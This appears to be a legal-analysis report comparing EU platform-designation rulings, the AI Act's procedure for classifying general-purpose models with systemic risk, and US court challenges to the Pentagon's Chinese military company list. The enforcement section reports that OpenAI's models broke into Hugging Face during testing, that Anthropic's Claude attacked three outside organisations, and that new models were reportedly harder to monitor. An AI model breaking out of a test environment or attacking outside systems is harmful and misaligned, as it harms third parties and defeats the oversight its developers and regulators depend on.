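Under the Act, the Commission "may" open a market investigation when a company's arguments are strong enough. Biondi added a protection for companies by reading this to mean that the Commission must open an investigation before it can reject those arguments.

Schrepel searched 1,061 EU judgments and found the phrase "high degree of plausibility" only in the ByteDance ruling. In ordinary competition cases, the Commission must prove its case and a company can bring new evidence to court. The Digital Markets Act reverses both rules. Schrepel accepts that the legislature designed it this way, so the criticism is more of the Act than of the judges.

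### Facts that changed before the decision

Meta brought the first successful challenge to a gatekeeper designation, as Harneys' *EU Court partially annuls Meta's “gatekeeper” designations under the Digital Markets Act* (2026) noted. The dispute concerned Facebook Marketplace, where people buy and sell goods. The Commission had counted Marketplace's business users by looking for "power sellers". That criterion stopped working on 31 July 2023, five weeks before the designation, when Meta limited how many listings each user could publish.

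The Commission relied on data from 2020 to 2022 and designated Marketplace anyway. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-1078/23* (2026), this was an error of law. The user thresholds are measured over past years, but a service must also be of a type that the Act covers. For Marketplace to qualify, businesses had to be able to use it to sell to consumers, and the Commission had to judge that on the facts at the time of its decision. The Commission's statement of reasons was also inadequate because it had not properly analysed the new limits.

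The court required the Commission to examine whether the new limits had removed all businesses from Marketplace, but did not decide that they had. The ruling therefore does not establish that a company can avoid designation just by changing its product at the last minute. Similarly, an authority would have to examine the effect of a safeguard that a developer added to an AI model after the authority had tested the model but before it issued a designation.

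The victory had little practical effect. Republic World's *Meta Loses Challenge Against EU Gatekeeper Label for Messenger* (2026) reported that the Commission had already dropped Marketplace's label in 2025, after the service fell below the user threshold. The Commission had also ended the Digital Services Act designation of the adult site Stripchat before the General Court ruled in October 2026 on a challenge by its owner, Technius. According to the headnote in InfoEUROPA's *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-134/24. Technius LTD/Comisión* (2026), the court decided that case anyway because Technius still had an interest in the outcome.

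The Commission did better in disputes over what counts as one service. The General Court held that it could count all Messenger users, although Meta wanted to exclude those who also used Facebook. In July 2026 the court also treated Apple's app stores for different devices as one service, because they all connect developers with users (Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026)). A law on AI models would need its own rule for when a new version counts as a separate model.

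### Zalando and Amazon: counting users and attacking the threshold

Zalando, a German fashion retailer, sells its own stock and lets other sellers offer goods on its website. Only the second activity makes it an online platform under the Digital Services Act. More than 83 million people a month used the site. Zalando argued that the Commission should count only about 30 million of them, which would have left it well below the threshold. It had calculated that figure from the other sellers' share of sales.

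The General Court rejected this argument in September 2025. The Law Society Gazette's *Court dismisses Zalando's EU challenge* reports that Zalando could not tell which visitors had seen the other sellers' products, so the Commission could treat every visitor as having seen them. The judges also rejected the company's claims that the rules were too uncertain, treated companies unequally and were disproportionate.

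The presumption about visitors is convenient for the Commission, but it makes the result depend partly on a company's record-keeping. A retailer that tracked its visitors more closely might have avoided designation. Zalando also complained that the law was inconsistent because there was no common method for counting users (heise online's *Classification as VLOP*). Its appeal raises six grounds, including that the court reversed the burden of proof (MLex's *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal* (2026)).

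Amazon challenged the threshold itself, arguing that online shops do not pose the societal risks the Act is meant to address, and that designating them breached its freedom to conduct a business and its right to equal treatment. The General Court dismissed the case in November 2025. The legislature has wide discretion, and the judges found no manifest error in its view that a marketplace with over 45 million users could spread illegal products or content to a large part of the population. They accepted that the duties could be expensive but thought consumer protection justified them.

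Amazon said it intended to appeal, according to SpaceDaily's *EU court confirms Amazon subject to bloc's digital rules* (2025). The company had won an interim order in 2023 suspending its duty to publish an archive of advertisements, but the Court of Justice overturned the order in March 2024.

### The supervisory fees and the wrong legal form

The Digital Services Act requires designated platforms to pay for their own supervision. The Commission divides its costs among them according to their user numbers, up to 0.05 per cent of each provider's worldwide annual net income. Because platforms count their users differently, the Commission developed a common method for the fees, which it set out in the individual decisions of November 2023 that set each company's fee.

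Meta and TikTok sued separately and won on the same day in September 2025. In the TikTok case, the General Court of the European Union (2025) held that the counting method was an essential part of the fee, so the Commission should have adopted it in a delegated act. A delegated act is a general rule that the Commission makes under a statute and that the European Parliament or the Council can veto. The Commission had instead used implementing decisions, which apply existing rules to particular cases and are not subject to that veto.

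The court annulled the decisions but kept their effects in place, for at most twelve months after the judgments became final, while the Commission adopted the method properly. It did not find that the method was inaccurate or that the companies owed nothing.

This ruling can be reconciled with the Zalando case, in which the designation survived without any common counting method, because the Act says that the Commission "may" adopt a delegated act on counting users for designation but "shall" adopt one on calculating the fees. Precision also matters more for a fee, which changes with every user counted. A designation depends only on whether the number exceeds 45 million, so a rough count is good enough for a platform with 83 million users.

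An AI authority would have the same problem if a statute required general rules for estimating training compute or scoring safety tests, but the authority first explained its method in a decision about one developer. A court could annul the decision even if the method was scientifically sound. Adopting the method beforehand also lets other developers comment on it and check their own models, but the authority then needs a quick way to update it when better tests appear.

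### What a clean threshold gives up

The designations have mostly survived because the Commission had little to prove. The legislature had already decided which numbers mattered, and judges rarely overturn that kind of policy choice. The figures often came from the companies themselves. When the Commission made mistakes about ByteDance, the presumptions were enough to support the designation without the faulty reasoning. The Commission lost on Marketplace, where it had to analyse a change that the past figures did not capture, and on the fees, where it had to devise its own measurement method.

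A user count measures how many people a platform reaches, not what happens to them there. Zalando maintained that its curated shop posed no systemic risk, but under the Digital Services Act this would not matter even if it were true. A forum with 40 million users that was full of illegal content would fall below the threshold and avoid the extra duties. The legislature accepted such errors to get a test that is quick to apply and hard to dispute.

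The Digital Markets Act corrects some of the errors its thresholds cause by letting companies rebut the presumptions and letting the Commission investigate services below the thresholds. This takes longer and leads to more disputes. Article 52 of the EU's AI Act also lets developers rebut a presumption. How much evidence the authority should demand depends on how well the threshold identifies dangerous models. A high standard of proof would do little harm if most models above a computation threshold were dangerous, because few developers would have a good case, but it would leave many false designations in place if only a minority were.

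## The EU procedure for AI models, 2024 to 2026

The AI Act combines the two methods that the EU had used for platforms. A general-purpose AI model enters the regulated class automatically if it is capable enough, which the law presumes when its training used more than a stated amount of computation. The European Commission can also designate a model by individual decision. Either way, the provider (the company that develops the model and puts it on the market) must test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. But the provider's opportunities to object, and later to have the model removed from the class, depend on how the model entered it.

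### The threshold and the two kinds of designation

Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act (European Commission official text, as amended in July 2026), a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps performed by a computer.

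This definition is relative to the best models, so the class should shift as they improve, but the threshold of 10²⁵ operations stays the same until the Commission changes it. Article 51 requires the Commission to update the threshold and add benchmarks by delegated act when necessary, but includes no benchmark itself. A model that matched the best ones with fewer operations would belong to the class, but its provider would have to work that out without an official test.

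Article 52 of the EU AI Act gives the European Commission two powers to designate a model as having systemic risk. The Commission can designate a model with systemic risk if the provider failed to notify it. It can also designate a model based on the criteria in Annex XIII, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Only the second power clearly covers models below the threshold.

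| Route into the class | Who acts | When Article 52 lets the provider object | Reassessment clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | The provider notifies the Commission | With the notification | Does not apply |
| A model that the provider failed to notify | The Commission designates | No stage provided | Does not apply |
| Annex XIII criteria | The Commission designates | No stage provided | Applies after six months |

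### What the Commission considers under Annex XIII

The annex lists seven criteria:

- the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the amount of computation used for training, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time or energy;
- the kinds of input and output, including specific types such as biological sequences, and the state of the art for each kind;
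- the results of benchmarks and evaluations, including how many tasks the model can do without extra training, how autonomous it is and what tools it can use;
- its reach in the EU's internal market, which the law presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access;
- the number of registered end users.

The Commission must take these criteria into account, but the Act does not weight them or require a model to meet a minimum number of them. None of them concerns the probability of harm. The Commission has to compare the model with the most advanced ones and, as with large platforms, does not have to forecast harm.

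This approach is weak because several criteria measure size or popularity. Article 51 covers models with either capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission could try to designate a widely used but unremarkable model mainly for its reach, and some of those designations would be false. EU judges would probably defer to the Commission's weighing of the criteria unless they found a manifest error.

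### Alerts from the scientific panel

The European Commission appoints the panel's 60 independent experts, most of them academics, for two years at a time. They advise the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models. Under Article 90 of the Act, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions of Article 51.

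*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* sets out the steps for an alert. Panel members can start preparing one on their own initiative. If they need information from a provider, a third of the panel can authorise a request to the AI Office, which decides within two weeks whether to support it. A majority of all the members, 31 if the panel is full, must vote for the alert, and the alert must give reasons. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to demand information, evaluate the model or request safety measures. It must inform the AI Board, which represents the member states, before it acts. If it decides on none of these, it closes the alert.

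The regulation does not require anyone to tell the provider about an alert or to ask for its comments. This matters because Article 52 allows the Commission to designate a model following an alert, although the AI Office will normally gather evidence first. Neither text gives the provider an opportunity to respond between the alert and the designation.

Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts from August 2025, a year before it gained its full powers. The Commission did not announce the panel's appointment until 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), so for the first ten months there was no panel to raise an alert.

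### Notification and rebuttal

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the high-impact condition, or after it becomes known that the model will. Companies reserve computing power long before they start a large training run, so a provider may know before its model exists that the model will cross the threshold.

The provider can try to rebut the classification, but Article 52 provides for this only "with its notification". It must give "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, the model does not present systemic risks. A provider that notifies early therefore has to argue about a model it has not finished training. In guidelines of July 2025, the Commission treated the rebuttal mainly as a question of capability. It accepted that the evidence could include predicted as well as actual benchmark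 results, though predictions cannot show that a finished model turned out weaker than expected.

Article 52 also leaves room for a different argument, because the presumption concerns capabilities while the rebuttal concerns risks. A provider might concede that its model is as capable as the best ones but argue that it poses no systemic risk, for example because it refuses all biological questions. The Commission could answer that the refusal is a safeguard the provider has added, not a specific characteristic of the model, and that a user might remove it. That answer would be hard to counter if the provider had published the model's weights. A provider that keeps the model on its own servers would have a better case, but its safeguards would then depend on its continued good conduct, which the Act's duties are meant to secure.

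If the Commission finds the provider's arguments insufficient, it rejects them and the model stays in the class. The standard of proof is uncertain. The General Court demanded "a high degree of plausibility" from ByteDance partly because the Digital Markets Act uses the word "manifestly". Article 52 omits that word but requires the provider to "demonstrate" the absence of systemic risk, which may prove just as demanding. Unlike the Digital Markets Act, Article 52 also sets no deadline for the Commission's answer. The provider has to carry out the duties while it waits, because the classification follows from the AI Act itself.

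The system also depends on providers counting their own computation honestly. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarised an open letter in which The Future Society and other campaign groups urged the EU to build the capacity to check what providers declare about computation and test results. Without such checks, a provider that undercounts could keep its model out of the systemic-risk class until someone noticed.

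### Reassessment and the published list

A provider whose model the Commission designated under Annex XIII can request a reassessment once six months have passed since the decision. The request must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since then. If the Commission keeps the designation after reassessing the model, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. The Commission "may" reassess the model, so it can decline, and Article 52 sets no deadline for its reply.

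Because a request for reassessment must give new reasons, a provider can make one after removing a dangerous capability. If the provider instead believes the Commission's original test was faulty, that reason is not new, and it would have to go to court within the usual two months. It could ask for reassessment if a later study exposed the fault, but the Commission might reply that only the study was new.

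The clause covers only models designated under Article 52(4), not those that entered through the computation threshold or that the Commission designated because the provider had failed to give notice. This limit is hard to justify. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations might match the most advanced models when it is released and lag far behind them two years later. It would then no longer fit the definition of high-impact capabilities, but its provider would have no express right to ask for a new decision. The Commission could remove whole groups of older models by raising the threshold. A provider could also send an informal request and sue if the Commission refused, arguing that the duties had lost their legal basis. The Kadi II ruling against relying on outdated facts might not help the provider, because it concerned a renewed individual decision, not a continuing classification by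 statute.

In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission treated everything a provider does to a model after the main training run as part of the same model's life. A routine update therefore does not take a model out of the class, and the Commission does not need to designate each version separately. This avoids the repeated relisting that burdened people on the sanctions lists, but it also means that a designation can outlast the version on which the Commission based it.

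The Commission must publish a list of all models with systemic risk and keep it current, while protecting trade secrets. The list would help expose missed designations, because rivals and researchers could see which models were absent.

### The 2026 regulation on evaluations and fines

Article 92 of the Act lets the Commission test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* added detailed rules in July 2026. These took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

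The Commission can demand access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, up to the level of access that the provider's own staff have. When it chooses outside experts, it must consider any ownership ties, shared staff or contracts with AI providers during at least the previous twelve months. The provider can object to an expert, and the Commission may end the appointment if the provider proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert does not qualify. The Commission can appoint members of the scientific panel directly. Neither regulation expressly bars someone who voted for an alert from later evaluating the same model, although the provider could raise this as an objection.

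The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging that would record the tests. This prevents the provider from recognising a test and preparing its model for it. But it also leaves the provider without its own record of what the evaluators did, so the provider can challenge their method only if the Commission discloses it.

The regulation gives providers substantial rights when the Commission is considering a fine. The Commission first sends the provider its preliminary findings. The provider then has at least 21 days to reply and can ask for more time. Its reply can be up to 50 pages long, plus supporting evidence. The provider can see the file only after it has received the findings. It gets every document mentioned in them, with confidential passages removed. A limited number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can read the documents on the file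 unredacted, as long as they keep them secret.

This restricted disclosure improves on the arrangement the Ninth Circuit suggested for the Al Haramain charity, because it includes technical experts. A lawyer with a security clearance could judge whether a bank record showed a payment, but would struggle to tell whether a test had overstated a model's skill at virology. The provider's engineers cannot review the unredacted material, even though they may know best why the model behaved as it did. The outside experts can ask the Commission to release a non-confidential version to the provider, but have only a week to do so.

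In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold a document even from the outside experts if disclosure would harm the party that supplied it more than it would help the defence. The right of access also does not cover internal documents of the Commission or the scientific panel. A provider might therefore see the test results behind an accusation but not the panel's discussion of whether they were convincing.

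### Interim measures

Before it opens proceedings for a fine, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. It must make a prima facie (first-sight) finding that the provider has infringed the Act, and show urgency because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The article that creates this power does not require a prior hearing. It also sets no maximum duration for the measures, and the freeze on KindHearts was similarly open-ended.

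A provider could challenge the legal basis of such an order. The Commission adopted the regulation under two articles of the AI Act that let it set arrangements for evaluations and procedural rules for fines. A power to ban a model from the market seems to be more than a procedural rule, and a provider could cite the ruling on platform fees to argue that this power belonged in the AI Act itself. The Commission could reasonably answer that Article 93 of the Act lets it ask providers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But that article less clearly supports an order made before any investigation has finished.

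The interim power requires an apparent infringement, so it does not cover a provider that has followed every rule but whose model turns out to have an unexpected and dangerous ability. In that case, the Commission would have to rely on Article 93.

### Who gets a hearing before a designation

The 2026 regulation grants the right to reply and the right to see the file in proceedings for fines. Both rights begin when the Commission issues preliminary findings, which it does not have to do before designating a model. A more general provision requires the Commission, whenever it sets a time limit under the AI Act, to take account of the affected party's ability to exercise its right to be heard. The provision assumes that such a right exists but does not create one for designations.

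Article 94 of the AI Act may give providers procedural rights when the Commission designates a model. It extends to them a rule from the EU's 2019 regulation on product inspections, under which authorities must state the exact grounds for a measure and normally give the business at least ten working days to respond first. But the Commission could argue that the rule does not apply to designations, because Article 94 is in the part of the Act about supervision and enforcement, while the designation power is in the part about classification.

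Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights fills the most serious part of the gap. It should apply to a designation under the AI Act as it did to ByteDance's, entitling the provider to a hearing and access to its file. It should also apply when the Commission rejects a rebuttal, although a provider that has already submitted its arguments may be allowed to respond only to points it could not have anticipated. A provider whose model merely crosses the threshold gets no hearing under Article 41, because the Commission has not yet made a decision about that model.

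The Charter does not set the number of days, guarantee that outside technical experts can read the evaluators' methods, or specify when the file must be open. The provider would have to argue each of these points with the Commission and, if it lost, in court. The Commission could voluntarily follow its 2026 rules in a designation, which would remove most of these arguments with little added burden.

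Because of this difference between fines and designations, a provider could also see the evidence behind a designation too late to challenge it. Suppose the Commission designates a model after a brief exchange of letters, and the provider does not sue. A year later the Commission proposes a fine for inadequate safety tests and opens its file, which shows that the original evaluation was badly flawed. The deadline for challenging the designation has passed, so the file would help the provider contest the fine but probably not the designation.

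### A biology model below the threshold

ESM3, a family of protein-design models from EvolutionaryScale, shows how the Annex XIII route might work. A user gives the model part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present, but argues that the Commission could designate it.

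The paper's case has two parts. First, ESM3 must count as a general-purpose model, which under the Act means that it displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The paper cites a recital (an explanatory passage at the start of the Act) indicating that models with at least a billion parameters and large-scale training should qualify. The smallest version of ESM3 has 1.4 billion parameters. Second, the Commission would apply Annex XIII, which mentions biological sequences. The paper also divides a biological attack into seven steps and concludes that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including design and weaponisation.

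The provider's best reply is that ESM3 is not a general-purpose model, so Annex XIII does not apply. Under the indicative test in the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a general-purpose model is one that was trained with more than 10²³ operations and can generate language, or images or video from text. ESM3 works with proteins, not human language. The guidelines also list models of weather or physical systems as examples that fall outside the Act. Annex XIII mentions biological sequences, but this does not defeat the reply, because the legislature may have been thinking of language models that can also handle such sequences.

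The guidelines do not bind the courts, and the Commission wrote that each case needs individual assessment. But EU courts expect the Commission to follow its own published guidelines or give good reasons for departing from them, much as Judge Collyer required of the US regulators in the MetLife case. If the Commission designated ESM3 without first revising the guidelines, the provider would have a strong argument against the designation. Qureshi and colleagues would prefer the Commission to revise the guidelines and designate the model.

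The computation figure gives the provider another argument. The paper attributes 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations to the smallest version, which would be ten times the guidelines' indicative figure. This seems to be a mistake. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the units of training data. With 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens, the result is

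6 × (1.4 × 10⁹) × (7.71 × 10¹¹) ≈ 6.5 × 10²¹,

or about a fifteenth of 10²³. The same calculation for the largest version, with 98 billion parameters, gives about 4.5 × 10²³, which is much closer to the published number. This matters because the two versions differ in risk. Anyone can download the smallest one, whereas users reach the largest only through the company's servers, which filter requests. The version that is easiest to misuse is therefore the one with the weaker claim to be general-purpose, and a designation would have to state clearly which version it covered.

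Even if ESM3 were general-purpose, the Commission would have to show that the model's capabilities or impact were equivalent to those of the most advanced models. ESM3 may lead its field in protein design without matching them across a broad range of tasks. The Commission could answer that Annex XIII refers to the state of the art for each type of input and output, which suggests a comparison with other biology models. That is a reasonable reading, but the evidence of danger is thin. The paper acknowledges that its ratings for the seven steps are judgements, and it does not test whether ESM3 helps anyone carry them out. Other researchers it cites think that current biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real-world risk.

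The Commission's power to evaluate models might supply better evidence, but Article 92 covers checking a provider's compliance with the Act and investigating models already in the systemic-risk class. Neither purpose quite fits testing an undesignated model to decide whether to designate it. An alert from the scientific panel may solve this problem, because Article 90 lets the Commission use its investigative powers to assess the matter the panel raised. Without an alert, EvolutionaryScale could contest the testing itself.

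### The route to the EU courts

A provider can ask the General Court to annul a designation, and can appeal the ruling to the Court of Justice on points of law. It should also be able to challenge a decision to reject its rebuttal or to maintain a designation after reassessment, because such decisions determine its legal duties. It normally cannot challenge an alert, the opening of proceedings or preliminary findings, because these only prepare for a later decision.

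A provider whose model is classified as posing systemic risk because it meets the computation threshold has no decision to challenge at first. It can obtain one by submitting a rebuttal. It could also ignore the duties and dispute the classification if the Commission fines it, but that would be risky. The court can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, whereas it can only uphold or annul a designation.

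To have the duties suspended during the lawsuit, the provider must show an arguable case, urgency and serious harm that a later victory could not repair. Ordinary compliance costs rarely meet that test because they are financial. A ban on releasing a model might, especially if the model would be obsolete by the time the court ruled.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

The Commission's power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their safety duties, so the AI Office was already treating some models as having systemic risk. Those models may have been classified through the threshold, so the questions do not imply that the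 Commission had designated any model.

Press accounts of the enforcement work between August and early December mention no designation under Article 52 and no successful rebuttal. The European Commission's page on the scientific panel, last updated in November, lists no qualified alert, though it does list a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers had lost control of models. The lack of reported rebuttals is weak evidence that none succeeded, because Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of the models in the class but not the arguments of providers whose models stay out of it.

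The Commission's best-known inquiry concerns the conduct of two companies rather than the classification of their models. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the model-hosting platform Hugging Face during testing, and Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had attacked three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. In November the AI Office asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. Uuk noted that it also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

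*彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家* (黃, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both answered the second round by 24 November. The Commission had not found an infringement or imposed a fine. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January. If the Commission then issued preliminary findings, the companies could use their rights to a hearing and to access the file under the 2026 regulation.

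The main legal dispute is whether the Act covers what happened. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, said that the Act clearly does not apply to testing. An unnamed Commission official answered that it can apply once a model escapes from the test environment and affects the EU market, noting that Hugging Face has customers in the EU.

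The same dispute would arise over designating an unreleased model. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research or development before they are put on the market. A provider may have to notify the Commission of a model that is still in training, but could argue that the Commission cannot designate it until release. If the provider publishes the model's weights on the day of release, anyone could copy them before the Commission had finished hearing the provider.

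## The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, 2021 to 2026

The Pentagon has repeatedly had to defend its list of "Chinese military companies" in court, whereas the European Commission has not yet had to defend the designation of an AI model. The Pentagon's list names technology firms on the basis of short internal reports. Between 2021 and 2026, courts ruled on the listings of Xiaomi, Luokung, Hesai, DJI and WuXi AppTec. Each company won at least part of its case, but Hesai and DJI are still on the list.

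### Two statutes and a growing set of penalties

Congress first ordered a list of "Communist Chinese military companies" in section 1237 of the defence act for 1999. The law called for yearly updates, but the Pentagon published nothing until June 2020. By then the section covered any company owned by, controlled by or "affiliated with" China's army or a government ministry.

A listing had little direct effect until November 2020, when President Donald Trump barred Americans from buying the securities of listed companies. A second order in January 2021 gave Americans a year to sell any securities they already held in those companies.

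Section 1260H of the defence act for 2021 created the current list. A company qualifies if it has certain links to the Chinese military or to particular state bodies, or if it is a "military-civil fusion contributor" to China's defence industry. Military-civil fusion is China's policy of using civilian companies to strengthen its armed forces. In December 2024 Congress widened both categories and required the Pentagon to publish its reason for each listing. The statute does not require the Pentagon to warn a company before listing it.

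The list began as a report, but Congress later attached penalties to it. The federal trial court in Washington described those penalties in *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026).

| Rule | What it means for a listed company |
|---|---|
| Pentagon contracts | Since 30 June 2026, the Pentagon may not sign, renew or extend a contract with it |
| Lobbying | The Pentagon may not contract with a firm whose lobbyist also represents it |
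| Homeland Security | A similar ban applies to this department's contracts |
| Energy | It cannot receive certain grants, loans and other support |
| BIOSECURE Act | If it works in biotechnology, the government can put it on a second list, which will stop federal contractors from using its services in their government work |

Congress added these penalties without adding a right to a hearing. A public list of risky AI models could change in the same way if a later law barred agencies from buying any model on it. The authority that keeps the list would then be using a procedure designed for public warnings to decide who may sell to the government.

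The list has also grown. According to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026), the June 2026 additions included Alibaba, Baidu, the carmaker BYD and the robot maker Unitree. The Pentagon removed ten entities because it found they did not operate in the United States.

### Xiaomi and Luokung

The Pentagon listed the smartphone maker Xiaomi on 14 January 2021 without giving a reason. After Xiaomi sued, the government produced a two-page memo that relied on two facts: China's industry ministry had honoured Xiaomi's chief executive as an "Outstanding Builder" of Chinese socialism, and Xiaomi planned to invest in 5G networks and AI, which the Pentagon considered essential to modern military operations.

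In *Xiaomi Corporation v. Department of Defense* (2021), Judge Rudolph Contreras suspended the listing three days before the investment ban would have taken effect for Xiaomi. The Pentagon's memo did not explain how either fact met the statutory test. It also misquoted the test as covering companies affiliated with China's defence industry, when the statute required that a company be owned or controlled by an entity affiliated with that industry.

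The government argued that Xiaomi was "affiliated" with the military because the word could mean having a common purpose or shared characteristics. It did not claim that the Chinese state owned or controlled Xiaomi. Contreras rejected that reading of "affiliated" and required common ownership or effective control. The award did not show such control, since hundreds of other entrepreneurs had received it. The investment plan did not show it either, because 5G and AI were becoming standard in consumer electronics.

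Luokung, which processes mapping data, first appeared on the list as "Luokong". The company said the Pentagon corrected the name only after Luokung sued, according to a summary by the law firm Willkie, *Luokung amends complaint to further challenge US sanctions* (2021). In *Luokung Technology Corp. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2021), Contreras read "affiliated" the same way and suspended this listing too.

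The government did not try to fix the record behind either designation. In May 2021 it and Xiaomi jointly proposed an order to end *Xiaomi Corporation v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2021), and the court cancelled the designation. Luokung dropped its lawsuit in June after a new executive order allowed Americans to buy its shares again, as Law360's *Luokung Technology Corp. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2021) noted. Neither company was on the first section 1260H list, which the Pentagon published that month.

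Contreras's reading of "affiliated", which required common ownership or control, does not help companies much today. Section 1260H now defines the word much more loosely, as "in close formal or informal association".

### What counted as substantial evidence

The Pentagon did better in 2025, when Judge Paul Friedman of the same court upheld the listings of Hesai, which makes laser sensors, and DJI, which makes drones. By then the government could rely on the broad definition of a military-civil fusion contributor.

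In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense*, Friedman accepted that the company contributed to China's defence industry. Shepardson (2025) reported in *China-based Hesai appeals ruling over US linking firm to Chinese military* that the evidence included the military uses of laser sensors and Hesai's cooperation with Chinese agencies. Contreras had refused to infer an affiliation from Xiaomi's interest in technology with military uses, but Friedman was deciding whether Hesai contributed to the defence industry, and a product's military uses are better evidence of that than of the army's control over its maker.

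One statutory criterion is location in a military-civil fusion enterprise zone. Hesai objected that this could cover thousands of companies, including Amazon Web Services, Volvo and Qualcomm. According to Export Compliance Daily's *DC Court Upholds Hesai's Designation as Chinese Military Company* (2025), Friedman answered that the statute plainly made location in a zone enough to meet that criterion, but he agreed that the Pentagon must also find a "meaningful connection to the Chinese military" before listing a company.

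In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2025), Judge Friedman rejected several of the Pentagon's grounds, including ownership, which he thought required some control over the company and not just a shareholding. But DJI stayed on the list because he accepted that it contributed to China's defence industry and received state assistance through its recognition as a "National Enterprise Technology Center". The Pentagon needed to meet only one of the statute's alternative criteria, so its mistakes on the others did not change the outcome.

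The D.C. Circuit agreed in August 2026 that a news article about this recognition was enough evidence of state assistance. DJI, one of 1,636 recognised centres, argued that it had only been eligible for the benefits. The judges thought the article's statement that such a centre "enjoys many policy benefits" naturally suggested that DJI was receiving them. DJI's lawyers also wrote in their brief that the company had never received any such assistance, but the court gave this no weight because it was only their assertion.

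DJI could have tried to prove the point with its accounts, but the Pentagon listed it in 2022, 2024 and 2025 without advance notice. An early chance to respond matters more when an authority needs so little evidence, because a court may uphold a mistaken inference that the company could have corrected.

The D.C. Circuit sent back to Friedman the blacked-out finding that DJI contributed to the defence industry. He may now read the classified explanation and decide whether DJI or its lawyers can see any of it.

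### WuXi AppTec and the misread percentage

WuXi AppTec develops and makes drugs for other companies and earns about 70 per cent of its revenue from American customers. The Pentagon listed it in June 2026 with a one-sentence justification. The internal report supporting that justification gave three grounds, and Chief Judge James Boasberg found that the report misdescribed its sources for each one.

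The first ground was that a Chinese state-owned aviation company held 5.32 per cent of WuXi through an investment fund. That figure was actually the share of the fund's money invested in WuXi. By WuXi's calculation, the fund had invested about $200,000 and owned roughly 0.001 per cent of the company. A 5.32 per cent stake would have cost about $850 million, more than forty times the fund's total assets.

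The other two grounds were WuXi's supposed research partnerships with universities under a defence agency and with a military hospital. The Pentagon had relied on a Chinese government table of approved drug studies, in which WuXi or its subsidiaries appeared only as a "third-party laboratory". The applicants were other organisations, mostly global drug companies, and one was the University of Michigan. Boasberg observed that if WuXi's more remote role made it a Chinese military company, the same logic would make the university one too.

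WuXi met Pentagon officials in August 2024 and November 2025 and answered their questions in writing. But the deputy defence secretary told Congress in October 2025, before the second meeting, that WuXi should be on the list, and the company did not see the report until it sued. The meetings were of little use to WuXi because it did not know which allegations to answer. If the Pentagon had sent WuXi a draft, the company could have corrected the percentage in a short letter.

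Officials could easily make a similar mistake with AI test results. If a model raised novices' success rate at a laboratory task from 10 to 15 per cent, an official might describe this as a 50 per cent improvement, and a colleague might later write that half the novices succeeded. The developer would probably notice the error at once, but a judge might not.

Boasberg suspended the listing on 7 August 2026. WuXi had shown that customers were already cancelling projects, that it could not recover the losses because of the government's legal immunity, and that customers who had moved drug production elsewhere were unlikely to return. An AI developer might find permanent harm harder to prove, since many of its customers can switch back to a model more easily than a drug company can move production between factories.

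### Hesai's appeal

The Pentagon first listed Hesai in January 2024. Hesai sued in May, and the Pentagon then told the court that it had new information. On 15 October it withdrew the listing and immediately relisted Hesai, citing additional reasons and evidence that it had not first shown the company. Judge Friedman did not decide whether this breached due process, because he thought any breach was harmless.

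The D.C. Circuit reversed his decision on 18 August 2026. It held, as in the earlier terrorism cases and *Ralls*, that the government had to disclose the unclassified material it planned to rely on and let the company respond before the listing became final. The company's protected interest was its eligibility for government contracts. The court did not decide whether a company that had disclaimed any interest in such work could make the same argument.

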